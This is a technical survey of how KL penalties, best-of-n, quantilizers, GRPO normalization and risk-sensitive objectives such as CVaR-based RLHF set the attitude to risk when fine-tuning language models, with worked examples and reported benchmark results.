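Best-of-n gives each reward a weight that depends on its rank as well as its probability, and it overweights high rewards. The economists John Quiggin and Menahem Yaari developed rank-dependent theories of this kind in the 1980s as alternatives to expected utility. Best-of-n is a case of Yaari's version, which keeps utility linear in the outcome, so the entire attitude to risk lies in the weights.

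With n = 5, best-of-n puts weights of 0.03, 0.56 and 0.41 on the rewards 0, 1 and 5, so the expected reward is 2.61. A gambler with these weights would value a single draw from the reference at 2.61, although its mean is 0.9. Best-of-n achieves that average because the sampler chooses which draw to keep. For n = 2, the expected reward is the mean plus half the average gap between two independent draws, which is 0.9 + 0.61 = 1.51 in the example. The average gap plays the same role here as the variance does in the chi-squared formula.

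Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as common, because a response must appear among the n draws to be selected. It therefore has the same guarantee about hidden costs as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The quantilizer has a mean reward at least as high, 3 against 2.61 in the example, because it has the highest mean reward of any policy within this n-fold cap.

The upper limit on best-of-n's KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is exact if ties are negligible. Let v be a response's rank under the reference, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Ranks are uniform for a single draw and have density nvⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n, so the divergence is

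∫₀¹ nvⁿ⁻¹ log(nvⁿ⁻¹) dv = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For a finite set of responses, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter bounds from the exact probabilities. In the example with n = 5, the formula gives 0.81 nats, while the true divergence is 0.68. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so moving 10 nats from the reference takes about 60,000 draws per response.

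Exponential tilting gives the highest mean reward at any given KL divergence, so best-of-n cannot beat it. For normally distributed rewards, the gap is small. With n = 16, best-of-n raises the mean by 1.77 standard deviations, and tilting with the same divergence raises it by 1.92. With n = 100, best-of-n raises it by 2.51 and tilting by 2.69. This is consistent with Monteiro Paes and colleagues' finding that best-of-n came close to the limit in practice. The gap is larger in the three-response example, where tilting gives a mean reward of 3.08 at 0.68 nats and best-of-5 gives 2.61.

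Best-of-n loses reward there because it uses only the order of the scores. If the reward model scored the best response 500 instead of 5, best-of-5 would still return it 41% of the time. Ignoring the size of the scores wastes information when they are accurate, but it limits the damage when one of them is far too high.

### How the rules treat extreme rewards

How fast u grows determines which reward distributions a penalty can handle. Exponential utility needs tails that fall at least exponentially fast, the chi-squared penalty needs a finite variance, and a cap or best-of-n needs only a finite mean.

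In the earlier example, where rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³, the KL-regularized objective has no maximum. With a chi-squared penalty at β = 1, the maximum is 1.88, compared with a mean reward of 1.5. The average reward is 6.96 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and 6.29 for best-of-100. If the probability fell like 1/t² instead, the variance would be infinite and the chi-squared objective would have no maximum either, but the quantilizer and best-of-n would still have finite average rewards.

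The Rényi penalties that Zhang and colleagues tested connect several of these rules. A budget on the order-2 Rényi divergence is equivalent to a chi-squared budget, and a budget on the infinite-order divergence is a cap on the largest probability ratio.

In the table below, R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, and p is an event's probability under the reference.

| Rule | Implied valuation of the reference's rewards | Treatment of the upper tail | Maximum increase in any event's probability |
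|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Exponential certainty equivalent with κ = 1/β | Weight grows exponentially with reward; no maximum for heavy tails | Factor of exp(R/β) |
| Chi-squared penalty | Mean plus variance/(2β), until some probabilities reach zero | Weight grows linearly with reward; needs a finite variance | Factor of 1 + R/β |
| Cap of 1/q on π/π0 (quantilizer) | Upper-tail CVaR: the mean of the best fraction q | Equal weight throughout the best fraction; needs a finite mean | Factor of 1/q |
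| Fixed budget of K nats | Entropic value at risk | Exponential weight, with β adjusting to the rewards; no maximum for heavy tails | No fixed factor; probability at most (K + log 2)/log(1/p) |
| Best-of-n | Rank-dependent mean with cumulative weights Fⁿ | Weight depends only on rank; needs a finite mean | Factor of n |

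## How reward scale and training practice set the risk coefficient

The risk coefficient κ = 1/β is measured per unit of reward, so its size can't be interpreted without knowing what one unit is. If developers double every reward and leave β unchanged, the tilting weight becomes exp(2r/β), the same as if they had kept the original rewards and halved β. In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 5, doubling the rewards at β = 1 raises the share of the best response from 90% to 99.8%, as does lowering β to 0.5 with the original rewards.

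The ratio of the rewards' spread to β has no units and is more informative than β alone. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, σ/β fully determines how far the optimal policy diverges from the reference policy and how many standard deviations the mean reward rises. Two developers who both report β = 0.05 may therefore be training with very different attitudes to risk if their rewards differ in spread.

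### What one unit of reward means

With an automatic check, one unit of reward is usually the difference between passing and failing. If the reward model is learned, the size of the unit depends on how often people agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds of winning a comparison by e, about 2.72. Tilting multiplies the response's probability relative to another response by the odds that it beats the other, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, a response that wins 73% of comparisons against another has its probability relative to that response multiplied by about 22,000.

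Log-odds measure how reliably people prefer one response, not how much the difference matters to them. Nearly everyone prefers a summary without a spelling mistake, so a mistake may lower the reward by several points, while a high-stakes choice that divides people may change it by almost nothing. Noise in the labels also shrinks reward gaps. If people prefer one response 90% of the time, the gap is 2.20 points, but if a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, that response wins only 70% of the recorded comparisons and the gap falls to 0.85. For this pair, the noise has the same effect as multiplying β by 2.6.

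The reference policy can also outweigh the preference. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the optimal policy favors the response people prefer only if the reward gap divided by β exceeds the reference's log-odds against that response. With a 90% preference and β = 1, the optimal policy still favors the other response if the reference produces it more than nine times as often as the preferred one. At β = 0.1, the reference would have to produce it more than about 3.5 billion times as often.

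### Changing the shape of the reward

Nothing forces developers to maximize log-odds. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write a more general objective,

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed comparison policy, and Ψ is any nondecreasing function. Choosing the log-odds, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), gives ordinary RLHF when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Under this choice, raising a response's win rate from 50% to 60% is worth the same as raising it from 99% to 99.33%.

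The log-odds also have no upper limit. If one response always beats another, the reward gap is infinite and the optimal policy never gives the loser, whatever β is. A small dataset can produce this result by chance, since a response that wins 80% of comparisons on average will win its first three about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that RLHF partly avoids the problem because reward models underfit such data, whereas DPO is more exposed because it has no separate reward model. They propose Ψ(p) = p instead, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so tilting cannot multiply the odds between two responses by more than exp(1/β).

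Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the reward model but transform its scores with a concave function,

u(r) = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response that counts as good enough, and u is the log-probability of beating it. Choosing r_ref also fixes the reward's zero point, which is otherwise arbitrary but affects the result of any nonlinear transformation.

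The table compares the three choices at β = 1, where p is the probability of beating a fixed comparison response. The last two columns show how much more weight the tilting gives to the response with the higher win rate.

| Quantity maximized | Tilting weight | 50% against 10% | 99.9% against 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ordinary RLHF) | p/(1 − p) | 9 | 10.1 |
| Log-probability (log-sigmoid) | p | 5 | 1.01 |
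| Probability (identity) | exp(p) | 1.49 | 1.01 |

A concave transformation changes the attitude to risk over the original score. The weight v(r) = exp(u(r)/β) now acts as the utility function, and Pratt's measure of risk aversion, with its sign reversed, gives a risk coefficient at each score:

κ(r) = v″(r)/v′(r) = u′(r)/β + u″(r)/u′(r).

If u(r) = r, the risk coefficient is 1/β. Where u flattens, the first term shrinks, and the second is negative because u is concave. For the log-sigmoid, the formula becomes (1 − p)/β − p, where p is the probability that the response beats the reference response. At β = 0.1, the coefficient is 4.5 when p is 50% and −0.89 when p is 99%, and it changes sign at 91%. The valuation is therefore risk-seeking among mediocre responses and risk-averse among very good ones.

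The same transformation implies a different attitude to risk over the win probability p itself. The weight is p^(1/β), so the valuation is risk-neutral at β = 1, risk-seeking when β is below 1 and risk-averse when β is above 1.

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation with PPO on a small version of PaLM 2, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They set r_ref for helpfulness at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, and based r_ref for harmlessness on canned refusals such as "I can't answer that". If the two judgments are independent, the sum of the transformed scores is the log-probability that a response is good on both counts. A response that wins 90% of comparisons on each quality has the same raw total as one that wins 45% on one quality and 99% on the other, but its probability of being good on both is 1.8 times as high.

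Aligning to the transformed sum gave better results at every level of KL divergence, and results with the raw sum got worse at high divergence. One of the two judges was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the training reward's errors.

### Fixed coefficients and controllers

Even with a fixed reward scale, β does not determine how far training goes. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over the original model's responses, then found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments they let a controller adjust β after comparing the current divergence K with a target K*:

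e = clip((K − K*)/K*, −0.2, 0.2), and new β = β · (1 + 0.1e).

β rises when the policy's KL divergence exceeds its target. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The targets were 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. For summarization, β was instead fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, which correspond to risk coefficients of 10 and 33 per standard deviation of reward.

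With a controller, training determines κ instead of the user setting it in advance. The controller adjusts β to hold the KL divergence near a fixed target, so β depends on the scale of the rewards. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, a target of 10 nats corresponds to β = 0.22.

Controllers can also react too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive coefficient starting at 0.05 moved far from the original model. Partway through the run, the penalty came to dominate the reward, so the reward began to fall. Without a penalty, PPO reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence.

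The risk coefficient also depends on whether the training code sums or averages the penalty over tokens. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) notes that if later tokens are not discounted, the expected sum of the per-token divergences equals the divergence of the whole response. Penalizing each token by β times its log-ratio and adding the results therefore gives the same κ as penalizing the complete response. Averaging instead divides the penalty by the number of tokens. A divergence of 10 nats over 24 tokens then counts as 0.42 nats, and for a 1,000-token response, a nominal β of 0.05 becomes an effective β of 0.00005.

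Reward scale also affects how fast a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for a given gain in reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward's variance under the initial policy. Even if a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, the policy can learn slowly when the scores are too close together. Multiplying the scores by c multiplies their variance by c², so Razin and colleagues normalize them before comparing reward models. But normalizing over all prompts together still leaves some prompts with a wider spread of scores than others, and a single β implies a stronger tilt on those prompts.

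### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO normalizes rewards within the group of responses it samples for each prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) gives the standard formula, which adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If one response in a group of eight passes a test, its normalized reward is 2.65 and the others get −0.38, whether a pass is worth 1 point or 100.

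As a result, doubling all rewards is no longer equivalent to halving β. In the original units, the risk coefficient is 1/(βs), where s is the standard deviation of rewards for that prompt under the current policy. With pass-or-fail rewards and β = 0.04, the coefficient is 50 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 251 for one that it solves 1% of the time. For reward-model scores, normalization stretches even trivial differences within a group, including noise, to the same spread.

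Dividing by the standard deviation does not make GRPO averse to variance. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), the standard deviation is that of rewards under the policy that generated the samples, so it is a constant when the algorithm evaluates a new candidate policy, and a candidate does not score higher for having less variable rewards.

But the normalization changes where training ends. Suppose the reference policy passes a test half the time and β = 1. With unnormalized rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy passes 73% of the time. If each round instead tilts the reference by rewards normalized under the latest policy, the pass rate rises to 88%, then 96%, then 99.3%. As failures become rare, the standard deviation shrinks and the normalized gap between passing and failing grows, so the effective risk coefficient keeps rising until the added constant limits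 it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves under mild assumptions that the pass rate converges to a fixed point above the reference's.

This calculation assumes a penalty on KL(π‖π0). *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* finds that, at the policies where GRPO settles, its usual penalty is essentially the reverse divergence, KL(π0‖π). The resulting policy is not an exponential tilting of the reference policy, so 1/β is only a rough guide to GRPO's attitude to risk.

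### Coefficients in use

Developers have moved from controllers that adjust the KL coefficient to small fixed coefficients, and for many reasoning models to no KL penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10* surveys practice up to 2026.

| Recipe | KL coefficient β |
|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summarization (2019) | 0.1 and 0.03 |
| Default for GRPO in TRL, Hugging Face's training library (early 2025) | 0.04 |
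| open-instruct, an open training codebase (2026) | 0.05 |
| GRPO applied directly to the OLMo-2-7B base model | 0 |
| TMax, a recipe for agents that use a computer terminal (2026) | 0 |
| GLM-5 and Kimi K3 (2026) | No KL penalty |

The coefficients are not directly comparable because the recipes measure reward and add up the penalty in different ways.

Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. In the TMax experiments, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models, so there is less over-optimization for the penalty to prevent. A different problem in training agents that take many turns is that the policy being updated can drift away from the slightly older or numerically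 different version that generated the samples. Newer methods limit that drift by ignoring tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions, but they do not keep the policy near its starting point.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the ideal optimum hardly depends on whether β is 0.05 or 0.001. *GIST* (2026) applies exponential tilting to this case, which multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). At β = 0.05 the factor is 485 million, enough to raise a pass rate of one in a million to 99.8%. The benefits of dropping the penalty in these runs therefore more likely come from faster learning than from a better optimum.

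### The attitude that remains without a penalty

As β goes to zero, κ goes to infinity. When β is exactly zero, the objective is the mean reward, so all policies that always pass are equally good, and training remains risk-neutral toward randomness in the environment.

With only two reward levels, a risk attitude over reward makes no difference within a prompt, because every increasing utility function ranks policies by their probability of passing. The scoring rule matters more, because if a program that stops with an error and one that deletes the user's files both score 0, training treats them as equally bad.

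The KL-regularized objective is risk-neutral across prompts because it averages their certainty equivalents. Two prompts worth 1 each therefore score higher than one worth 2.5 and one worth −1, which average 0.75. Moving the average over prompts inside the logarithm would make the objective risk-seeking across prompts. At β = 1, the uneven pair would then be worth 1.84, while the even pair would still be worth 1.

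Without a penalty, common algorithms differ in how they weigh success rates on different prompts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several of them maximize the average of h(p), where p is the probability of answering a prompt correctly and h depends on the algorithm. For REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, h(p) = p. For sampling until an answer is correct and then imitating it, h(p) is close to log p. For GRPO, h(p) is close to arcsin √p, because dividing the gradient of p by the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) produces the gradient of 2 arcsin √p.

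The next table shows what a one-point improvement is worth, relative to an improvement from 50% to 51%.

| Method | h(p) | From 1% to 2% | From 98% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 |
| Imitating correct samples | log p | 35 | 0.51 |
| GRPO | arcsin √p | 4.2 | 4.2 |

REINFORCE is neutral to how success rates vary across prompts. Imitating correct samples favors even success rates, because it maximizes the logarithm of the success rate, which is concave. GRPO's function is concave below 50% and convex above it, so GRPO favors even success rates among hard prompts and uneven ones among easy prompts. These differences matter only when the model can't solve every prompt, since a policy that always answered correctly would be optimal for all three.

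In a run without a penalty, the stopping time can play the role of β. In the derivation of the optimal policy's improvement, each response's probability changed in proportion to how far its reward was above or below the mean. If training followed that rule exactly, stopping after time t would give the reference tilted with κ = t, the same policy as a penalty with β = 1/t. Real gradient steps don't follow it exactly, so early stopping is only loosely equivalent to a penalty. Ziegler and colleagues saw a related effect with the penalty in place. On a task where they could estimate the best possible reward at each divergence, PPO was still well short of that reward after 2 million samples, and more training closed most of the gap.

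A policy trained without a KL penalty may still stay closer to the reference than its objective requires. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which reinforcement learning tended to find policies with a small KL divergence from the original model among those that solved a new task. For a pass-or-fail task, the closest policy that always passes is the reference restricted to its passing responses, which is also the limit of the KL-regularized optimum as β goes to zero. If the reference passes 10% of the time, that policy is only 2.3 nats from it.

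### The diversity-loss argument

Developers often keep a KL penalty to preserve variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that at common settings even a perfect optimizer would produce little variety, because the optimal policy itself has little. Their argument starts from the ratio between any two responses under that policy:

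log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

If the reference policy gives two responses equally often, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy depends only on their reward gap and β. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely, so two responses of nearly equal quality cannot both stay common.

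If the rewards are equal instead, the reward term disappears and the responses keep their reference ratio for every β. A correct proof that the reference produces a thousand times less often than another stays a thousand times rarer. Lowering β only makes both proofs more common relative to wrong answers.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, one value of β makes the two responses equally likely:

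β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π0(y₁) − log π0(y₂)).

In one example, the common response has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the rare one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives β = 0.13. In the simulation, the policy favored the common response at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10. A higher risk coefficient moves the policy from common responses with fairly high rewards to rare ones with higher rewards, and the range of coefficients that produces both often can be narrow.

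*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the optimum cannot collapse completely because it gives a positive probability to every response the reference can produce. This is correct, but a response with probability 10⁻⁴³ will never be seen in practice. A stronger reply to the diversity-loss argument is that when correct answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps all the variety the reference had among them, though it adds none.

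The experiments suggest that learning dynamics also contribute to collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most chose 1, which was more likely under the original model. Any run that settled on 2 can't have reached the optimum, where 1 remains more likely.

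Simple gradient ascent can cause this kind of collapse. If a policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each response, then for two responses with the same reward r, ascent on the mean reward changes log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) at the rate

(π(y₁) − π(y₂)) · (r − E_π[r]).

While some responses still fail, r is above the mean, and the most probable correct answer extends its lead over the others. An early lead due to sampling luck can grow in the same way. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes this pressure to maximizing mean reward, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

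GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward in a different way, which they call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). Among responses that score above a threshold, they pick the one with the highest reference probability, z, and give every other response y above the threshold the reward

r(z) + β log(π0(z)/π0(y)).

The added term exactly cancels z's higher probability under the reference, so the optimal policy gives all good responses equal probability. The term is small when β is small. At β = 0.001, it adds only 0.014 to the reward of a response a million times rarer than z.

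In the task with two correct answers, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often without losing accuracy. On creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 1.45 with one version of MARA and 1.60 with the other, against 1.32 with GRPO, as judged by a reward model not used in training. Training with MARA also led to more distinct answers, though a measure of diversity in meaning did not improve. In a drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 high-scoring molecules on average, compared with 6,569 for the standard algorithm, with similar structural variety.

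## Fine-tuning methods that choose a risk attitude

KL-regularized training weights a rare disaster only in proportion to its probability. Several groups have replaced the average reward with another functional (a rule that turns a distribution into a single number) to select an attitude to risk on purpose. Most kept the KL penalty, so two attitudes act at once. (Training a model to prefer safe gambles when it makes decisions is a separate approach.)

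### Training on the worst outcomes

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) wanted models to continue hostile text without adding to the hostility. Their method, risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), replaces mean reward with CVaR, the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In each iteration, the policy responds to a batch of prompts, a fixed model scores the responses, and PPO updates the policy. The updates use the whole batch at first, so that the policy also learns from good responses, and then gradually narrow to the lowest-scoring fraction α. The method keeps the KL penalty and adjusts its coefficient β with a controller like that of Ziegler and colleagues.

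The researchers fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively and to continue other text without toxicity. They compared average scores (higher is better) on the most negative or toxic prompts.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

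The gain on film reviews is the largest but also the least certain, with standard deviations of 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for RA-RLHF across three seeds. In a single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the score rose from −1.51 to −1.11.

The tail in these tests consists of the worst prompts, not the worst responses. Prompts are drawn by chance, so RA-RLHF mainly changes the attitude to chance rather than to the policy's own choices. If a model gave one terrible response in a hundred to ordinary prompts, the test results would barely change.

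A better score also doesn't necessarily mean less harm. One film review called the movie awful and the plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". RA-RLHF continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which contradicts the start of the review, but the classifier gave it 0.69 and gave RLHF's continuation −1.50.

As α fell from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.2, average reward over 5,000 test samples also rose, from 1.57 to 1.74 to 1.76, although protecting against bad outcomes normally lowers the average. Fluency declined, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns less probability to a fixed sample of good text. Perplexity rose from 46.3 to 47.5 to 48.6.

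A smaller KL coefficient would produce the same pattern, and the mathematics suggests why. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) puts a mixture of the mean and CVaR inside a KL-regularized problem, for models that generate data by removing noise step by step. It fixes a threshold η, solves the ordinary problem with an altered cost, and then searches for the best η. With CVaR alone, and written in terms of reward, the altered quantity is

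η − max(η − r, 0)/α.

Below the threshold, each point of reward counts 1/α times as much, so the tilting weight grows like exp(r/(αβ)). In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 5, at β = 1 and α = 0.5, the best threshold is 5. Every response then lies at or below it, so the optimal policy is the same as if β were halved. A policy that controls the randomness can avoid bad outcomes by becoming less random, which raises both its mean reward and its divergence from the reference.

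To separate the effect of risk aversion from that of a weaker penalty, one would have to compare models at equal divergence from the reference. Chaudhary and colleagues' controller had a fixed divergence target, but under RA-RLHF it measured divergence only on the selected responses, so the two models being compared may have ended at different divergences.

CVaR also discards most of the data when α is small. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* suggests that one could estimate CVaR by sampling only from responses below the threshold.

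### One model for many risk levels

RA-RLHF requires a new training run for every α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one policy that takes α as an input, so that a user can change it without retraining. They apply CVaR separately to each prompt, and the random quantity is the penalized reward of a response,

G = r − β log(π/π0).

A small network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and α. The policy update replaces the reward with η − max(η − G, 0)/α and includes a correction because G depends on the policy. The model adjusts to the risk level through five sets of extra attention parameters, which a small network mixes in proportions that depend on α. These add about 1% to the model's size.

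The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at levels in between. The table gives the average score over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses for a task about avoiding harmful answers and for film reviews. The last row uses a separately trained RA-RLHF model for each test level.

| Model | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
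|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Separate model per level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

On film reviews, training for the tail improved the worst responses and lowered the near-average score by 0.10. The standard deviation across five seeds was about 0.25, so that drop could easily be due to chance. On the safety task, the model trained at α = 0.1 did better on both measures, either because the model trained at α = 0.9 had not finished learning or because the α = 0.1 model had moved further from the reference.

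The risk-conditioned model nearly matched the separate models. Writing the risk level into the prompt of an untrained model gave a safety score of 0.98 on the worst 20%. As a check on the training signal, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model also compared answers, and it judged the separate models' answers safer than the risk-conditioned model's in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons.

In theory, the tilted policy π* is optimal for every value of the risk setting α. Every response has the same penalized reward G under π*, which is also the reason behind Ito and Kashima's result on deterministic environments. The mean of the worst fraction therefore equals the overall mean. No other policy can do better, because CVaR never exceeds the mean, and the mean of G is J, which π* maximizes. The setting can change behavior only because trained policies fall short of this optimum. If developers subtract the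 penalty outside the CVaR, as the diffusion method does, the optimal policy does depend on α.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human evaluation and have no rule for choosing α. They note that a user could raise α to make the model less careful, and they recommend restricting α to a tested range in high-stakes systems.

### Constraints on the whole distribution of costs

An earlier method, Safe RLHF, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which it calls the cost. It then maximizes KL-regularized helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average with a comparison of whole distributions. Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of responses do not exceed. One policy's costs are stochastically smaller than another's if its Q(q) is no higher at any q. This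 is the condition that economists call first-order stochastic dominance. The method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), requires

∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ m,

where m is the required improvement over the reference and w sets the attitude to risk. Equal weights treat all responses alike, CVaR weights count only the costliest fraction, and other choices rise smoothly with q.

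To compute the update, the algorithm samples responses, sorts their costs, and compares the two distributions using a smoothed form of optimal transport. Optimal transport measures how far one distribution must shift to match another, and the smoothing gives the comparison a usable gradient. A multiplier gives the constraint more weight while the policy violates it.

The formula does not quite enforce dominance, because it ignores the parts of the distribution where the new policy is worse. Suppose the reference always has a cost of 0, and a new policy has a cost of −12 in 90% of cases and 200 in the rest. With equal weights, the left side is 10.8, which satisfies the experiments' requirement of m = 10, although the average cost has risen to 9.2. Any policy that lowers the average cost by 10 also satisfies the equal-weight constraint, which is therefore weaker than the average-cost limit.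 The paper's guarantee of lower risk applies only if no part of the distribution gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that such violations typically approach zero late in training.

In tests of RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model used in training classified 55% of the starting model's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for RAD with CVaR weights. As expected, the CVaR version had lower costs among its worst responses than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and its responses won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. Versions with smoothly rising weights reached about 96% safe responses and roughly matched Safe RLHF's helpfulness.

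A better test of actual harm compared responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Against Safe RLHF, the CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons and lost 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between seeds. A version whose weights rise as a power of q did clearly better, winning 30.4% and losing 20.7%. The judge recorded only which of two responses was less harmful, so these results show how often each version beat Safe RLHF, not how severe its worst responses were.

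### Risk in the drift from the reference

TDPO, a token-level variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), measures how far each next-token distribution has drifted from the reference. At each position in a response, it averages log(π0/π) over tokens drawn from the reference, then sums these averages. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with CVaR or an entropic certainty equivalent. "Nested" means that the risk measure applies at every step, as in the risk-sensitive Bellman equation.

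The random element is the next token, and the quantity at risk is drift rather than reward. In the entropic case, the drift at each position becomes

(1/κ) log E0[(π0/π)^κ],

which is a Rényi divergence of order 1 + κ. The method, Ra-DPO, uses the loss −log σ(u − aδ). Here u is DPO's usual margin between the preferred and rejected responses, δ is β times the difference in drift between the rejected response and the preferred one, and a is a weight. One version blocks the gradient through the preferred response's drift, so this term restrains drift only on the rejected response. The derivation starts from a KL-regularized objective, so the ordinary penalty remains as well.

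In experiments with GPT-2 Large and two Pythia models, Ra-DPO generally drifted less than TDPO and ranked the responses in human comparisons at least about as accurately. These results don't measure harm. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general instructions, the better version of Ra-DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.7%, compared with 53.0% for the better version of TDPO and 44.7% for DPO. These win rates are weak evidence of quality, because the judge, which was based on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, often rated answers from such small models above those of a GPT-4 model.

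### Disagreement among several rewards

If training averages separate scores for each quality of an answer, a high score on one can offset a failure on another, as when a medical answer communicates well but omits something essential. *RVPO*, by Apple researchers Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), penalizes uneven scores. Ensemble pessimism also penalizes disagreement between scores, but its reward models all estimate the same quality.

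For each prompt, the method samples a group of responses and standardizes each reward within the group, giving scores Z₁ to Z_M for each response. It then combines a response's scores with a soft minimum:

A = −(1/k) log[(1/M) Σⱼ exp(−kZⱼ)].

This is the entropic certainty equivalent, with κ = −k, of an imaginary lottery that picks one criterion at random. The response itself is not random. For small k, it is approximately the mean score minus k/2 times the variance across criteria. At k = 2, a response with scores of 2 and −2 gets −1.65, while one with scores of 0 and 0 gets 0. An explicit variance penalty with weight 1 would give the first response −4, which is lower than either of its scores. The policy update uses A with a KL penalty, whose coefficient was 0.04 in the medical experiments.

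Those experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on 5 to 17 criteria per prompt and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions. The table gives scores for the 14-billion-parameter model, averaged over five seeds. The closest baseline, GDPO, standardizes each reward in the same way but averages the results.

| Method | Best checkpoint | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.207 | 0.042 |
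| GRPO with one overall score | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Hard minimum of the criteria | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |

RVPO's main advantage came late in training, when it deteriorated less than the other methods. At the best checkpoint, it led the other baselines by less than it led GDPO, and at 7 billion parameters GRPO with one overall score finished slightly ahead, at 0.160 to 0.152. The methods were about equal on tool-calling tests. HealthBench reports an average over questions, so none of these results measures rare failures.

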